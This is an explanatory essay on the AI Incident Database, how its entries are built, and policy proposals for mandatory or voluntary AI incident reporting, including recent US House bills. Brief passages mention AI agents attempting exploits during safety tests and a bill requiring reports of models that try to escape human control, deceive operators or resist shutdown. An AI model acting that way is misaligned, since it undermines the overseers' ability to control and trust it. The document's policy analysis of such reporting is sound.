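# The AI Incident Database and proposals for mandatory AI incident reporting

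## What the AI Incident Database records and how policy proposals use it

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a free public catalogue of events in which artificial intelligence caused or nearly caused harm. Its entries include robotaxi crashes, voice-cloning scams, court filings with invented citations, and wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches. Editors build the entries from published sources, mostly news stories, and no law requires anyone to report incidents to them.

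Since 2021, researchers have drawn on the AIID to argue that governments should collect such reports. Much of the debate is about who should do the reporting. *AI Incident Collection*, an explainer by Frase and Dixon from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, distinguishes three kinds. Under mandatory reporting, a law or regulation requires an organisation to report defined events, usually to a government agency. Under voluntary reporting, people and organisations choose whether to report, often with guidance on when and how. Citizen reporting comes from outside watchdogs such as journalists, academics and non-profits. The AIID runs on citizen reporting, which was the dominant kind when Frase and Dixon wrote, shortly before the EU finished its AI Act. They consider it flexible, with a good chance of catching unexpected harms, but also the messiest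 and least consistent of the three and unlikely to reveal the root cause of a failure.

### Who runs it

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, started work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that it was modeled on aviation, an industry that records and studies its failures. AI companies had no such shared record and kept repeating one another's mistakes. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, supported the early work, and the database opened to the public in November 2020. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit that McGregor and others founded to look after the database, now owns it. McGregor is executive director and Daniel Atherton is lead editor.

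The AI Incident Database is a small operation. Atherton has 902 new incidents on its contributor leaderboard, and all anonymous submitters together come second with 156. One person's reading therefore shapes a large part of the record. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, described a tight budget and rising hosting costs, and invited companies that sell AI governance and compliance services to become sponsors in return for early access to data and direct input into the database's development.

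Some of the people who write reporting proposals have also helped to build the AIID. Heather Frase, co-author of the CSET explainer, sits on its board. Helen Toner, who co-wrote CSET's 2021 paper on AI accidents, is an emeritus board member, and her co-author Zachary Arnold contributed to the criteria for what counts as an incident. CSET also supplied the scheme behind the AIID's *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*. CSET therefore cites the AIID as a close collaborator, and the two should not count as independent sources.

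### How an event becomes an entry

The AIID keeps two kinds of record. A report is a source document, such as a news article or an official notice. An incident is the editors' short account of the event, with its own number, and it can have several reports linked to it.

Anyone can submit a report. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, then have the editor check four things:

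- The source describes a specific event.
- The harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system (the "but-for" test).
- Someone or something suffered harm, or nearly did.
- The database does not already hold the event.

Material about a hazard with no event behind it goes into a separate category, the "issue".

An event counts as near harm here only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power meets this definition, but a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. The definition therefore excludes many of the close calls that an AI developer would see internally, where a safeguard worked as designed, even if somebody publishes them.

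Incident 1825 is a simple example of these steps. On 9 November 2026 the Japanese city of Toyooka began a trial of a self-driving bus. At 11:31 that morning the bus detected a large oncoming vehicle, moved left to avoid it and hit a stone wall. It was carrying six passengers, an operator and a safety officer, and nobody was hurt. The city suspended the service and said in a notice that the cause was unknown and under investigation.

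That notice is the report, which the AIID lists under 14 November. It gives the time of the event to the minute. The event easily meets the but-for test because the bus was steering itself. It less obviously meets the harm test, since nobody was injured and the entry has to rest on property damage or near harm. In the title, the editors state only that the bus struck a wall during a passenger trial, without giving a cause.

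If a newspaper later covers the crash, the city announces a cause, or someone sues over it, editors are supposed to attach the new document to incident 1825 instead of opening another entry. Counting reports therefore gives a much higher total than counting incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives figures of more than 3,000 reports and just over 750 incidents, or about four reports per incident.

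In the last step, editors classify the incident by naming the developer (who built the system), the deployer (who put it to use), the parties harmed or nearly harmed, and the systems involved. Outside groups add their own classifications. The AI Incident Tracker at MIT, for example, uses a language model to rate each incident from the AIID's reports for 13 types of harm, on a five-step scale from negligible to catastrophic.

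No one at the AIID investigates the incidents it records. Atherton and McGregor say their governing principle is that the database records public allegations and does not rule on every factual claim, which is why so many titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly."

### Size and yearly counts

In mid-November 2026 the newest incident number was 1828. The database has fewer entries than that because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates, and the number does not measure how many harmful events have occurred. The numbers also do not follow the order of events. For example, incident 1476, which editors added in 2026, concerns an arrest in Maryland in 2021. One number can cover many victims, as with incident 1824, a Taiwanese romance scam ring that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people.

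The number of new incidents gives a rough idea of how fast the editors work. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed 108 for the three months to the end of January 2026. Atherton listed 148 for May to July, and another 210 followed by mid-November.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of the field, is the usual reference for yearly counts. It lists 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The figure had stayed under 100 a year until 2022. Stanford HAI warns that its totals may not match the live database because editors keep adding incidents to past years. TechRound reported a lower figure for 2025, 346 incidents, from an analysis by the news site Cybernews.

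### What the entries cannot show

The AIID doesn't record how many bus trips, chatbot conversations or facial recognition searches went well, so it cannot give a failure rate. Even comparisons between places or periods are unreliable, partly because the counts depend on where people look for incidents. While following false AI-generated videos around Kosovo's 2026 election, Atherton searched back through the local press for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. As a result, at least fifteen of the 148 new incidents from May to July came from Kosovo. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred in a country or at a company.

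The entries also cannot show much of what happened inside an organisation. Paeth and colleagues concluded that uncertainty about an incident's cause, severity and technical details is unavoidable in this kind of work. Incident 1828 illustrates this, even though its source is about as close to the event as a public source can be. The research group Epoch AI published its own account of AI agents that attempted exploits on its website during safety tests by another firm, Trajectory Labs. Epoch did not name the model or developer because it had not independently verified which were involved.

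The dataset also lacks events that nobody published. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* states that because reporting is voluntary, the dataset is "inevitably subject to some degree of sampling bias", and that trends in it are only indicative until further analysis confirms them. Stanford HAI adds that coverage leans towards English-language media and high-profile incidents. MIT has worked on checking its classifier, and its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with expert reviewers. This work can improve the labels but cannot recover the missing events, and MIT does not claim that it can.

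### Four uses in policy writing

Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, used the AIID as a source of cases to show policymakers that AI failures were already happening. Their endnotes cite entries on self-driving car crashes, a wrongful arrest and harmful recommendations on social media. Other entries helped inspire their invented scenarios, including a fleet of driverless taxis that brake for a singer's face on bus advertisements and navigation apps that send drivers into a wildfire. One entry they used, on the Boeing 737 MAX, is not a clear example of AI because, as they note, the aircraft does not use machine learning.

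Arnold and Toner also recommended that the US government consider creating its own repository of AI accident reports and explore ways to get companies to disclose incidents. They listed confidentiality protections, common reporting standards and, as the strongest option, mandatory disclosure of certain types of incident. They used the AIID as evidence of the problem. Their models for the repository were the National Transportation Safety Board's aviation database and the centres through which companies share cyber threat information. They took their division of failures into robustness, specification and assurance from DeepMind's safety team. The paper does not support the claim, repeated in OODA Loop's later article *Is it Time for an “AI NTSB”?*, that they based both their framework and their recommendations on the AIID.

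CSET has continued to use the database this way. For instance, CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, which proposes combining the three kinds of reporting, links to individual entries.

Stanford HAI lists the rise in recorded incidents from 233 to 362 among the main findings of its chapter on responsible AI. The rise is good evidence that published accounts of AI harm are increasing, but it doesn't show that AI is causing more harm per use, since wider adoption, more press interest and more editorial effort would also raise the count. The same chapter includes a survey, run with the consultancy McKinsey, that reports rates rather than counts and gives a more mixed picture. The share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those affected, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

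Beside the AIID's figures, Stanford HAI prints a second series that readers can easily confuse with them. It comes from the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, an automated system run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, that gathers news in many languages. The monitor's numbers are far higher. It recorded a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month, while the AIID's 362 covers a whole year. By November 2026 the monitor held about 18,935 incidents and hazards, which are events that could lead to harm. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

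Automation also affects which events are recorded. One OECD entry concerns a claim that an AI model had replaced most of a company's software developers. The machine-written explanation describes the information as "unverified and anonymous" but still classifies the event as an incident. The AIID also accepts allegations, but a human editor must judge whether the source clearly supports the date, system, mechanism and harm. Stanford HAI keeps the AIID as its primary source because of this kind of reliability. A proposal that cites "thousands of AI incidents" may be using either database, so its source is worth checking.

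Policy proposals also use the AIID as a model for definitions and forms. Reporting rules need an agreed idea of what to report, and the AIID had years of practice in deciding what counts as an incident. McGregor, the AIID's founder, says that the OECD built its common reporting framework for AI incidents partly on the AIID's work, and that the framework led to work on incident standards at ETSI in Europe and the International Organization for Standardization. The AIID in turn credited the OECD's ongoing work when it revised its own definitions in 2022.

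The resulting definitions overlap but differ. The OECD definition, as quoted by Stanford HAI, covers events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. It lists injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal obligations, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The AIID also counts near harms as incidents, and an allegation is enough for inclusion. An event may therefore be an incident for the AIID and only a hazard for the OECD, so a reporting form based on one definition will not produce the same data as a form based on the other.

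*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses the AIID as evidence that public sources are not enough. It credits the AIID with important early progress but describes it as limited to tangible harms from deployed systems, and says that it and similar databases do not track anticipated risks, vulnerabilities or near misses. This is too strong, because the AIID's definition of an incident includes near harm, and since 2022 it has had an "issue" category for hazards. Still, a database of published sources will not include a near miss that only the developer knows about, or a dangerous capability that turns up in internal testing and is not made public.

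Kolt and colleagues propose that developers of the most capable models report directly, with the recipients depending on the type of information. Only government would receive details of how a model was built. Information on risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own reports.

They leave open whether the law should require any of this. In a voluntary scheme, companies could commit in advance and pay a deposit that they get back if they take part in good faith. A regulatory scheme would combine penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting with safe harbours, which shield a company from legal liability arising from its reports. They also warn that a company required to disclose the results of its safety tests may choose to test less rigorously.

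## The case for a legal duty to report

The argument for a legal duty to report starts with who holds the information about an AI system. The developer has the system's test results, training data and usage logs, and the organisation that deployed it knows its purpose and roughly how many people it reached. Journalists usually have none of this information. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) say that incident databases hold so little technical detail probably because developers often do not publish it and users cannot get access to it.

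Companies also have reasons not to report incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which studied reporting in nine other industries, mentions fear of liability and, for AI in particular, strong competition. Developers have already been reluctant to share data about their models and training. Voluntary commitments have not solved this. In July 2023, seven leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would let outsiders find and report vulnerabilities, but CSET pointed out that the commitments did not specify reporting incidents to any outside body.

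Governments learn about many AI failures when everyone else does. In *AI incident reporting*, a June 2024 paper for the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), Shaffer Shane wrote that the UK government should find out about new kinds of harm through a reporting process and "not through the news". With such a process, officials could see how AI fails in real use and adjust regulation, respond quickly to major incidents, and notice early signs of larger harms.

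Fast reporting matters most when the concern is national security. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have AI providers define in advance which events count as incidents and promptly notify a government agency when one occurs. The proposal is modeled on US rules for civil aviation, nuclear power and hazardous life-science research.

### CSET's hybrid scheme

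CSET turned the argument into a full scheme in March 2024, in Dixon and Frase's paper on hybrid reporting. The scheme has a legal duty at its centre but does not rely on it alone. Reports would go to an independent outside body, such as a government agency or a professional association, through three channels:

- **Mandatory.** Developers, operators and others responsible for a system would have to report defined incidents promptly. CSET left the definition for later work, including which harms, what scale and which companies it should cover.
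- **Voluntary.** Organisations could report events that fall outside the legal definition. CSET also expected this option to reduce resistance to the mandatory part.
- **Citizen.** Members of the public could report harm they had experienced or seen. CSET wanted the designers to involve the groups that biased systems affect most.

CSET calls the scheme "federated", meaning that one central authority sets minimum requirements and individual agencies and non-governmental bodies adapt them to their own fields. CSET bases this design on experience in US healthcare, where more than half the states require hospitals to report serious events based on a common national list, but many states altered the list, so their figures are hard to combine. Wei and Heim describe a similar problem in cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates.

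CSET proposes an independent agency, based on the National Transportation Safety Board, that would investigate significant incidents and recommend changes. The Board investigates transport accidents but cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations. CSET also suggests that AI systems could carry something like a flight recorder, which would save a snapshot of the model's technical data during an incident. CSET expects companies to raise concerns about trade secrets and security.

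CSET illustrates the kinds of harm involved with three AIID entries that volunteers submitted in May and June 2023. Incident 545 concerns Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association withdrew after it reportedly gave harmful diet advice. In incident 543, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the US stock market. Incident 550 is a crash in which a Tesla, allegedly on Autopilot, hit a student getting off a school bus.

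CSET does not test its scheme on these cases. A legal duty would help much more with some of them than with others. A 2021 federal order already required car makers to report crashes involving driver-assistance systems. The eating disorders charity would be easy to identify as the responsible organisation. But whoever made the Pentagon image would not report it, and the developer of the image generator might never learn that its product was involved.

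### What a report would contain

Dixon and Frase's January 2025 paper lists nine components that a mandatory report should include. They identified these by comparing the AIID and other databases with policy documents and with reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. The table below applies the components to incident 543, the paper's own example of an AI incident. The right-hand column relies on CSET's short summary of the case.

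| Component | Information required | Incident 543 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident or near miss | Incident |
| Type of harm | Physical, environmental, economic, reputational, public interest, human rights or psychological | Economic: a brief fall in the stock market |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical factors, such as malfunction or poisoned data; other factors, such as misuse or weak governance | A fake image spread on social media and a financial news site repeated it. Technical factors not given |
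| Severity | Remediability, level, distribution, number of people exposed, duration, ability to opt out, frequency | Duration: brief. Size of losses and number of people not given |
| Technical information | System card, model card and datasheet on the training data | Not given |
| Context | Purpose, sector, dates, location, reporter, existing safeguards | Image of a building near the Pentagon, May 2023. Safeguards not given |
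| People and organisations | Provider, operator and deployer; those affected, and whether they used the system | Investors, who had not used the system. Image generator and its developer not given |
| Response | What anyone did afterwards | Experts exposed the image as fake. Any action by the developer not given |
| Ethical impact | An assessment using a UNESCO or OECD tool | Not given |

The original news stories may supply a few more of the missing details, such as how far share prices fell, but are unlikely to supply the technical ones. Dixon and Frase found that incident databases, including the AIID, usually name the system and its deployer but much less often describe the model, its evaluation or its training data. The databases also often lack a systematic way to rate severity.

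Even the first row can be hard to complete from published sources. In an early set of CSET labels on the AI Incident Database, 41 incidents had caused harm, 15 were near misses, and another 44 were labeled "unclear/unknown".

A legal duty to report would make incident reports more complete when an identifiable organisation is in charge. After the bus crash in Toyooka (incident 1825), for example, the city could have supplied the context straight away and the developer could have attached its technical documents. The cause would still have been missing, because the city did not know it. Wei and Heim suggest a phased duty for serious incidents, with a short notice soon after discovery and details added as the investigation proceeds.

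Dixon and Frase include near misses in the duty to report because a near miss differs from an incident only in its outcome. Their example is a self-driving car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction. They exclude hazards that have not led to any event, because large numbers of such reports could overwhelm the system. They consider voluntary reporting more suitable for those hazards.

They also let regulators choose between fixed options and free text. Frase and Dixon had earlier described this trade-off using two US forms for detecting financial crime. The form for large cash transactions produces data that is easy to analyse. The form for suspicious activity has room for a written account, and its data is messier but much better for catching new kinds of crime. Since AI failures keep changing, an AI form needs a lot of free text, even though this makes the results harder to count.

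### Evidence from the AIID's own cases

CSET returned to the question in October 2025. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, does draw its cases from the AIID. Hoffmann derived six mechanisms of harm from CSET's earlier study of more than 200 AIID incidents, then checked them on a random sample of 200. Three are intentional:

- harm by design, as with apps that create fake nude images
- misuse of a system that its developer did not intend for harm
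- attacks on AI systems

The other three are unintentional:

- AI failures, such as errors and bias
- failures of human oversight
- integration harm, where a working system does damage because of the setting, as when scheduling software at Starbucks gave staff unpredictable hours

AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 sampled incidents, more than any other factor. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether somebody had misused an ordinary system or built one to do harm, because too little was known about the system. That distinction determines whether policymakers should act against users or developers. Hoffmann concludes that policymakers should prioritize mandatory reporting so that someone collects detailed information about the systems involved.

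This is good evidence that important facts are missing, but weaker evidence that a legal duty would get them reported. For example, the developer of an app for making fake nude images is unlikely to report itself.

Sometimes the responsible organisations don't know the facts either. Hoffmann describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. Its errors affected more than 19% of beneficiaries. Despite continuing complaints, neither the state agency nor the vendor found the problem until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. A duty to report known incidents would not have been enough, so the case is a better argument for CSET's investigation agency and for letting affected people report directly.

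Hoffmann also found that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly connected to a model's capability, and many of the cases involve simple, single-purpose systems. A duty that applied only to frontier developers would therefore miss much of what the AIID records.

### The proposal for the United Kingdom

CLTR addressed its 2024 paper to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI policy in the UK. British regulators would receive some incident reports under their existing powers, but Shaffer Shane thought these were unlikely to capture the new harms from frontier AI. The paper lists four kinds of incident that DSIT could miss:

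- failures in highly capable general-purpose models, such as discrimination or agents that pursue the wrong goals
- failures in the government's own use of AI, for example wrongly stopping someone's benefits
- misuse of AI, such as disinformation campaigns or work on biological weapons
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, including manipulation and dangerous advice

Shaffer Shane made three recommendations. First, the government should set up a system for reporting incidents in its own public services, perhaps by extending its transparency standard for algorithms. Second, it should ask regulators and experts where the most worrying gaps are. Third, DSIT should build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot AI incident database. The pilot would start with the most urgent gap and could eventually collect reports from all UK regulators.

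None of these steps would by itself require a private company to report anything. The paper makes a strong case that the government needs the information, but its immediate proposals are mainly about the government's own reporting and its ability to handle what it receives. Of the 30 academic and policy articles on AI incident reporting that Wei and Heim examined, 18 did not discuss whether reporting would be mandatory, and 14 did not discuss what would happen after a report arrived.

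CLTR's paper opens by stating that news outlets had recorded over 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems since 2014. Its summary does not name the database behind the figure. The figure is too high to be the AIID's count of either incidents or reports, which stood at 547 and 2,813 in September 2023. The OECD's monitor is the likely source, because its counts are on that scale.

### What compulsion has added in other industries

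CSET's most striking comparison of mandatory and voluntary reporting comes from hospitals in New York State. Between 1998 and 2003, the state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from the state. However, the two systems may not have counted the same things, because the Joint Commission's system covers "sentinel events", which cause death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. The legal duty to report probably explains part of the difference, but the ratio of about 63 to 1 is not a reliable measure of its effect.

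CSET also credits the New York data with making hospitals safer. The state used it to write new procedures to prevent surgery on the wrong patient or body part. Such events fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, though a drop of eight cases in one year could easily be due to chance.

The figures for cars have a similar problem. The US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. After its 2021 reporting order, it recorded 522. These must cover a shorter period than the July 2021 to May 2023 that CSET gives, because the official summaries it cites date from June 2022. The increase also looks larger than it was because the earlier figure counts investigations and the later one counts reports. Still, the order gave the regulator a regular supply of crash reports it had lacked before.

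Wei and Heim cite stronger evidence from cybersecurity. Kesari (2023) studied US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general, and found that they reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. The study measured harm to consumers, whereas the hospital and car comparisons mostly show that reporting increased.

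Wei and Heim cite an estimate that medical device manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the Food and Drug Administration's central database because the law requires them to. The estimate shows how much a regulator can depend on mandatory reports, but not how many of them manufacturers would have submitted voluntarily.

### What compulsion misses

Legal duties usually cover serious harm, such as deaths and major accidents, but most safety events are much milder. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. A duty limited to severe cases would exclude most of these events, but requiring reports of all of them could produce more than an agency can read.

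Companies can also exploit the wording of a duty. Some state breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Car makers exploited vague requirements by telling the road safety regulator that faults were not defects or had nothing to do with safety, and one manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the same faults. Definitions will be at least as difficult for AI, where researchers still do not agree on what an incident is.

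A single kind of reporter rarely sees every incident. Dolbeer (2015), also cited by Wei and Heim, estimated that US aviation reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that came from other sources. Information about AI incidents is probably scattered similarly among model developers, the companies that build products on their models, and users.

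### Why industries use both

In nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and medical products, companies have a legal duty to report incidents, and employees or the public can also report them through other channels. Wei and Heim attribute this to the different purposes of reporting. One is accountability, which requires a regulator that can punish a company for causing harm. Another is learning, which depends on people admitting mistakes and close calls, and they are less willing to do so if the recipient can fine them. Systems that pursue both aims are rare, so industries tend to build separate ones.

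The way Wei and Heim chose their cases limits their study. They started with 22 industries and kept only the nine with good public documentation and at least two types of reporting party, so their cases were bound to have more than one channel. They also did not weigh costs against benefits, and they say other measures might achieve learning or accountability better. Their study is more useful for designing a reporting system than for deciding whether to have one.

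The best-known voluntary channel is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, handed the system to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA cannot use them to punish anyone, with certain exceptions. The FAA also involved the industry early in the system's design.

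US railroads copied this model with much less success. NASA also runs their system, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be easier to persuade, given their rivalry and secrecy. The AI industry also has almost no labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

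## The case for starting with voluntary reporting

Sean McGregor intended the AIID to be one of several collections of AI incidents. He expected companies and governments to gather and share their own, which is why the organisation behind the AIID calls itself a collaborative. In a June 2026 essay, McGregor says that after eight years this has not happened in the way he hoped. His explanation leads him to favour starting modestly, with security data, agreed definitions and voluntary reports.

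### Why the shared system did not appear

McGregor begins with companies, which know the most about why their AI systems fail but also have the strongest reason not to record those failures. A person who sues for damages under tort law has to show harm, and an incident database lists harms. If a company keeps a detailed and honest record of what went wrong, its opponents in a lawsuit may be able to obtain it through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents.

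Recent cases have increased companies' legal risk. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly two thousand other lawsuits awaited the outcome. Character.AI settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits. Companies still collect user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. McGregor calls these "incident analogues" because they serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without describing anything as a harm.

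Governments have coordinated security data for decades, for example through CVE, a public list of known software vulnerabilities, and companies broadly accept that this helps them too. But regulators have no tradition of tracking the harm that software does, and collecting data that could make powerful companies liable is much harder politically. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission struggled to win the authority to publish data on hazardous products, and opponents still contest it.

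McGregor therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents and to label the data as covering security incidents. They can add other safety incidents once they have the capacity. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that does not increase liability.

McGregor's argument is about what is politically possible. He does not say that voluntary reports are more complete or accurate than mandatory ones. He also gives no figure for how often fear of lawsuits stops companies from keeping records, though Wei and Heim cite the same fear as a reason for silence.

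Starting with security would leave out much of what the AIID records. Attacks on AI systems are only one of the six mechanisms in Hoffmann's CSET study, and ordinary AI failures were the most common factor in its sample. A security database would have no obvious place for the eating disorders chatbot or the bus in Toyooka. Widening it later could also be difficult. McGregor recalls writing for the OECD, with Kathrin Grosse, that the security and safety communities have different priorities and methods, and that forcing one's norms on the other slows adoption. His advice to companies is similarly limited, because lessons kept among a company's own lawyers and engineers do not stop competitors from repeating the mistake.

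### The proposal for a national hub

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, had already proposed a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub for the US government. Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made the same case. Companies, researchers, whistleblowers and members of the public could all report to the hub. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards but does not regulate companies, would probably run it.

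The hub would accept hazards as well as incidents, using the OECD's definitions of both. A laboratory could therefore report a dangerous capability it found in testing, before any harm occurred and without telling the press.

Both documents cite the AIID, partly as a model and partly as a reason to build something else. Robusto names it as an inspiration for the hub. Croxton and colleagues say that the AIID and the OECD's monitor collect incidents mostly from the media, which probably cover a small fraction of the total, so the databases suit public accountability better than government analysis. Robusto argues that a database that cannot legally guarantee confidentiality will mainly hold events that journalists have already covered. Croxton and colleagues add that both databases depend on continued support from the organisations that run them, which is a fair concern given the AIID's tight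 budget. MIT's tracker rates incidents one by one, so their complaint that the AIID applies its classification schemes only at an aggregated level does not hold today.

To attract reports, the form would allow detailed answers but require very little information. Reporters could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and only government agencies would see sensitive technical details. Contributors who let the hub share a redacted version of their report could get earlier or fuller access to other contributors' reports. Employees would have protection against retaliation.

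The hub can promise companies only limited protection and benefits. Its staff could pass incidents to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, and Croxton and colleagues say only that "steps should be taken" to minimise retribution against organisations that reported voluntarily. They also expect reporting to build public trust and earn favour with enforcement agencies, but a company that reports anonymously would gain little trust or favour.

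Their rough estimate of the cost is $10–25 million a year, based on the initial funding for NIST's AI Safety Institute and the $73.9 million that a mandatory reporting programme for cyber incidents received in 2024.

### Two House bills

That September, Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a smaller version of the idea with Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Don Beyer. Their bill, the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), or H.R. 9720, would have had NIST adapt its National Vulnerability Database to AI and design a process for collecting voluntary reports of substantial AI security incidents. The Congressional Budget Office (2024), in *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, expected this to require three employees and $3 million over five years. That is far less than the hub would cost, largely because NIST would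 have had to plan a reporting system but not run it.

The bill had sponsors from both parties, a low cost and the support of SIIA, a software trade association. The House Science Committee approved it five days after its introduction, and *House Science advances two AI bills* (Axios, 2024) quoted Obernolte promising to fight for time on the House floor. That committee vote is the last action that Open States lists for the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), and the bill lapsed when the Congress ended. Its failure is a warning for McGregor's strategy, since even an inexpensive, voluntary bill centred on security did not pass, although it had little more than three months to do so.

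In June 2026 members of the House introduced two further bills, a week apart. Ross introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), H.R. 9333, this time with Beyer and the Republican Jeff Hurd. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, on his own. The first would create a voluntary reporting programme, and the second would make reporting a legal duty. The table uses the text of H.R. 9333 in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026).

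| | H.R. 9333 | H.R. 9477 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies, researchers, non-profits and public bodies that choose to | Developers of models that the Secretary of Commerce designates as potentially a significant risk to national security or public safety |
| What | AI flaws. NIST would also consider a process for incidents | Attempts by a model to escape human control, theft of a model, dangerous cyber or weapons capabilities, automation of AI research, some near misses |
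| When | No deadline | Within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that the event occurred; faster if serious harm is imminent or ongoing |
| To whom | NIST, or a university or research institution that it designates | The Secretary of Commerce, who must tell congressional leaders within 48 hours if serious harm is imminent or ongoing |
| Penalty | None | Up to $2 million per violation, with each day a separate offence |
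| Protection for the reporter | None | Exemption from freedom-of-information law; a bar on most uses against the developer |

H.R. 9333 depends on the term "flaw", which it defines as conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implied policy on an AI system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw is "not dependent on the presence of malicious intent or related harm." A diet chatbot that could give advice against its operator's policy would therefore have a flaw even if no one had read such advice.

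McGregor co-wrote *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper on reporting AI flaws, so the drafters may have taken the definition from his research. But the bill cites no source for the wording and never mentions the AIID.

The definition helps with the problem McGregor describes, because a company can report a flaw without documenting a harm. It also means that the national database would not be a government version of the AIID. The bill does not require a database for incidents. Instead, NIST would convene interested groups to define safety and security incidents, assess whether voluntary tracking would be useful and worth the cost, and work on guidelines, standard reporting methods and disclosure norms. NIST would have three years to report to Congress. The bill sets no separate deadline for the national database and authorises no money for it.

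Wei and Heim describe the lack of an agreed definition, so spending time on this is reasonable, but the government could wait years for useful data.

H.R. 9477 would move faster, giving the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set thresholds and issue guidelines. Developers could send a short first report and add facts later. The reporting duty would also cover companies that modify a model enough to bring it over a threshold.

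Many of the events it covers would be reportable even if they caused no harm. A developer would have to report a model that tried to deceive its operators or resist shutdown, even if staff stopped it at once. The developer would not have to report such behaviour if it appeared only in a test designed to provoke it, the model was not yet in use, and there was no sign that the model would behave similarly after release.

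The bill is stricter about other near misses, which count only if luck or some other circumstance unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented serious harm. Like the AIID's rule on near harm, this excludes close calls in which a safeguard worked, although such cases could show which safeguards are worth copying.

Neither bill has become law. The House Science Committee voted 29–0 for H.R. 9333 (*Full Committee Markup*), but none of the AI bills that House committees approved in summer 2026 had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows no action on H.R. 9477 since its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June.

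Without such a law, federal duties to report depend on the consequences of an event. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Some healthcare and financial companies must report leaks of personal data. If no such rule applies, a developer that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it. In October 2026, without waiting for Congress, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

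### Does fear of lawsuits favour a voluntary system?

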